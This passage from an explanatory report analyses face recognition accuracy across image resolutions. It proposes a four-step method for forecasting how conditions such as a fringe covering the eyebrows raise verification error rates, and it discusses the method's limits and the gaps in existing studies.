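The list is sensible, but the researchers based it on examples they picked as representative. They give no counts, so we can't tell how often a cap or a turned head causes an error, or how many errors fit none of the five descriptions. The 8-pixel figure is also not a sharp limit. The next table shows the network's accuracy on pairs of pictures at different resolutions, where guessing would give 50%.

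| Pairs of pictures | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs | 80.8% | 96.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Frontal and profile views | 62.4% | 80.9% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| Taken many years apart | 56.2% | 70.5% | 92.5% | 96.3% |

Narayan and Patel call the drop in accuracy minimal, which is fair for ordinary photographs down to 32 pixels but not below that. At 16 pixels the network got 4% of the ordinary pairs wrong and 29% of the pairs with a large age gap. An operator who rejected only faces below 8 pixels would still accept many pictures that the network cannot match reliably.

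### From information to prediction

Quality scores and trained predictors learn from past errors, so they may miss a condition that was rare or absent in the data, as face masks were before 2020. Knowing what a network depends on could fill that gap. The argument has four steps:

1. Find the information that the network depends on.
2. List the conditions that remove this information, or that make two people share it.
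3. Forecast how much each condition will raise the error rate.
4. Check the forecast on new images from the place where the system is in use.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, covering the eyebrows reduced accuracy more than covering any other feature, so eyebrows are a good test case. Suppose a bank that uses face verification wants to know what will happen when customers grow a fringe. It first adds a fringe over the eyebrows in pictures of volunteers, and finds that the similarity score against an unedited picture of the same person falls by 0.10 on average.

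For the second step, the bank lists what can hide eyebrows, including a fringe, a low hat, thick-framed glasses and a forehead so overexposed that pale eyebrows vanish. A fringe in only one picture should cause missed matches. The bank also has to consider what could make two people's eyebrows look alike. If a customer and an impostor both have a heavy fringe, the covered area may raise their similarity score, much as masks did in NIST's test when both people wore one, and this could cause a false match.

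The third step turns the fall in score into an error rate. Suppose same-person scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.45. The bank then normally rejects 0.6% of genuine customers. If a fringe lowers the whole curve by 0.10, the forecast error rate is 6.7%, about eleven times as high.

In the fourth step, the bank collects 500 logins by customers who have a fringe now but not in their stored picture, and whose identity it has confirmed in another way. It then counts the rejections. The forecast implies about 33, compared with about three if fringes made no difference, so even this small sample could show whether the forecast is roughly right.

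Existing quality measures might not detect a fringe that just covers the eyebrows. In the occlusion test by Yang and colleagues, which follows the ISO standard, the face region runs from the eyebrows to the chin and excludes the forehead. Such a fringe would hide only a small part of this region. The best algorithms in the test had an average error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may be as much as the fringe would add to the occlusion score.

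### Where the four steps can fail

The result of the first step may apply only to the kind of picture tested. Narayan and Patel write that networks use skin texture and other fine details in sharp images but rely on broad shapes when the resolution is low. A network might depend heavily on eyebrows in a good portrait but hardly at all in a low-resolution video frame, where it cannot separate them from the shadow of the brow. If so, the fringe experiment would have to cover every image quality that the bank's customers produce.

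Conditions also interact. In the table of resolutions, the error rate was 0.3% for ordinary pairs at 96 pixels, 3.8% with a large age gap, and 3.9% at 16 pixels. Adding the two increases predicts about 7% for pairs with both problems, but the actual rate was 29%. The collections differ in more than age, so the comparison is rough. Much of the excess arises because each condition pushes scores towards the threshold, so many more pairs are already close to it when the second condition is added. Adding the shifts in score instead of the error rates predicts about 22%, if scores follow a bell curve. Forecasts should therefore use scores rather than error rates, though even this method underestimated the errors here.

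A list of conditions for one product may be wrong for another. Closed eyes harmed only some of the algorithms in the 2018 psychophysics experiment. Norman and Farid report that the same picture correction fixed 42.1% of FaceNet's failed searches and 31.9% of ArcFace's. A customer can't rely on the fringe forecast of a bank that uses different software, and would have to repeat at least the first and third steps.

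The same problem arises when a vendor updates its software. In slides charting the false rejection rates of algorithms that one American company delivered to NIST between 2017 and 2026, Grother describes broad and lasting gains and warns against continuing to use old versions. But each new network may use different information, so an update could make the fringe harmless and might also introduce another weakness. The practical answer is to keep a fixed set of test pictures with fringes, hats, glasses and other known difficulties, and to test every new version on it before installation. This would catch the return of a known problem, but not a problem missing from the set.

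The last step requires knowing who is in the pictures, and police forces usually don't know. They can use solved cases, but those may be easier than the unsolved ones, especially if the police solved them with a face search. A border agency can count its missed matches because an officer checks the travellers whom the machine rejects, but an impostor who gets through may go unnoticed. Volunteers' identities are known for certain, but the two Corsight tests show that results from volunteers can differ greatly from one setting to another.

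Forecasts about false matches need far more data. If a shared fringe raises the false match rate from one in a million to ten in a million, a test needs about a million comparisons between different people with fringes to find ten errors. Comparing 1,500 such people with one another provides that many. They would also have to be like the system's users, since false match rates differ so much between groups.

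### How far existing studies have got

None of the experiments described so far on masks, hair, facial features, attribution maps or image quality completed all four steps. Zhang and colleagues completed the first step for eyebrows but made no predictions for real fringes. Bhatta and colleagues linked beards and baldness to the gap in false matches between men and women, but did not predict error rates for new pictures. Norman and Farid tested their predictions on pictures kept out of training, but they did not first establish what ArcFace depends on, and their test pictures did not come from a system in use.

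NIST's test of quality scores comes closest on the last two steps, because it checks predictions against real border photographs. But the scores only rank images from worse to better. They do not predict how many errors a given condition will cause, and most are not based on evidence about what a particular recognition algorithm uses. A vendor may have completed the whole sequence privately, since it has access to the network and sometimes to customers' images.

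NIST's border photographs would also suit a full test. Researchers could edit one set of pictures to measure how a fringe affects an algorithm's scores, publish a forecast of the errors, and then have NIST count the errors for real travellers with a fringe. NIST already has the travellers' identities on file, so the main extra work would be finding the photographs that show a fringe.
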